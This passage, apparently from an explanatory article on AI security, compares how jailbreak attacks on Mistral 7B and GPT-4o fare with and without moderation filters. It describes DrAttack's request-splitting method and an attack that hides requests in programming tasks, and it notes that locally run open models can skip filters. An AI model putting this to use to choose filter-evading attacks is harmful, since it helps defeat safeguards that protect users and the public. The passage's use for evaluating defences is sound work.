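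Filters can also change which attack is most dangerous. The most successful attack on Mistral 7B worked on 99% of requests without a filter, but on average only 4% of its attempts got past one. DrAttack, which breaks a request into smaller parts, worked on only 67% of requests without a filter, but 31% of its attempts got past one. A module that makes an attack more successful on the model alone could therefore be useless against a service with a filter if it also makes the prompt easier to detect.

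The share of attempts that get past a filter can overstate the success rate of the whole attack, because it includes attempts that the model refused. On GPT-4o, an attack that hides requests in programming tasks succeeded in 71% of attempts without a filter, and 41% of its attempts got past OpenAI's moderation service. The share that did both could be anywhere from 12%, the smallest possible overlap, to 41%. Measuring a module's gain against a deployed service therefore requires counting the attempts that pass every stage, with and without the module.

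Most of the attacks Xin and colleagues used weren't designed to evade filters, so their results have the same limitation as the original tests of the defences that Nasr's group broke. Attacks that disguise a request's meaning already did better against some of the filters. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, described earlier, most of the jailbreaks failed against the company's current classifiers, but one automated attack nearly always succeeded.

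Filters also protect only the services that use them. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the filters out, and then has to overcome only the model's refusals.
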